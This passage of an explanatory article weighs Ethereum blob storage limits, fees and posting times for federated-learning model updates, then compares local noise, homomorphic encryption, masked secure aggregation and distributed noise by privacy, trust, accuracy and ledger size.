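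Ethereum also offers cheaper, temporary storage in blobs, which are chunks of data that nodes delete after about 18 days. In January 2026, as ForkLog reported, Ethereum raised the limit from 15 to 21 blobs per block and the target from 10 to 14. Fees rise when usage stays above the target. Each blob holds 128 KB, so a masked update of 3 MB would not fit in one block even at the new limit. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reported that the next major upgrade was still on test networks in late November.

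Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If the project used all 14 target blobs in every block, posting one round of updates would take 16 minutes with masking, 22 minutes in plaintext, 5.5 hours with CKKS and 70 hours with unpacked Paillier. *Blob Analysis after Fusaka and BPO Updates* found a median of four blobs per block, so there is some spare capacity. But demand varies, and *Ethereum se tensa, los blobs suben 400% y los rollups pagan* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that blob fees rose by 400% on 4 October. *Block & Blob Propagation with PeerDAS* mentions that developers had hoped to raise the target to 48 blobs per block within 2026, but even then a round with unpacked Paillier would take 20 hours.

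Blobs are also unsuitable for aggregation by a smart contract, because contracts can check a commitment to a blob but can't read its contents. Deleting blobs does not guarantee privacy either, since anyone can keep a copy.

These limits rule out unpacked Paillier on Ethereum and make CKKS impractical there. Masked updates would fit in blobs if the clients could tolerate slow rounds and unpredictable fees. For most projects, the realistic choice on a public chain is to post hashes and keep the masked or encrypted files elsewhere. A plain hash of a properly masked update is safe from guessing because the mask makes the update unpredictable. The clients still have to transfer the files and arrange storage for them.

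### The techniques compared

None of the techniques hides who took part or when they posted. Participation itself can be sensitive, such as when a clinic joins a project on a rare disease. Posting times can also indicate how much data a client has, since training on more records takes longer. The final model is visible too, but noise limits what it reveals about any one client.

The table covers the same 50 clients, assuming they split any decryption key among themselves and post whole updates. The noise is chosen to give the published sum the same ε under local noise and under the combination.

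| Technique | What it hides | From whom | Trust assumed | Accuracy lost | Data on the ledger | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local noise | Each client's influence, up to ε | Everyone, including future readers | None in other participants | High: about 7 times the noise of a trusted server | 20 GB | Noisy individual updates, participation, timing, final model with noise |
| Homomorphic encryption (packed CKKS) | Individual updates | Anyone without enough key shares | Too few share holders collude, and the encryption remains secure | Almost none | 450 GB, including partial decryptions | Exact sum, participation, timing, exact final model |
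| Secure aggregation with masks | Individual updates | Readers and small coalitions | Too few clients collude, and the masks remain secret | Little, from rounding | 15 GB | Exact sum, participation, timing, exact final model |
| Masks with distributed noise | Individual updates, and each client's influence on the sum, up to ε | Readers and coalitions within the planned reserve | As for masks, and enough honest clients add their noise | Moderate: close to a trusted server, plus the reserve | 15 GB | Noisy sum, participation, timing, final model with noise |
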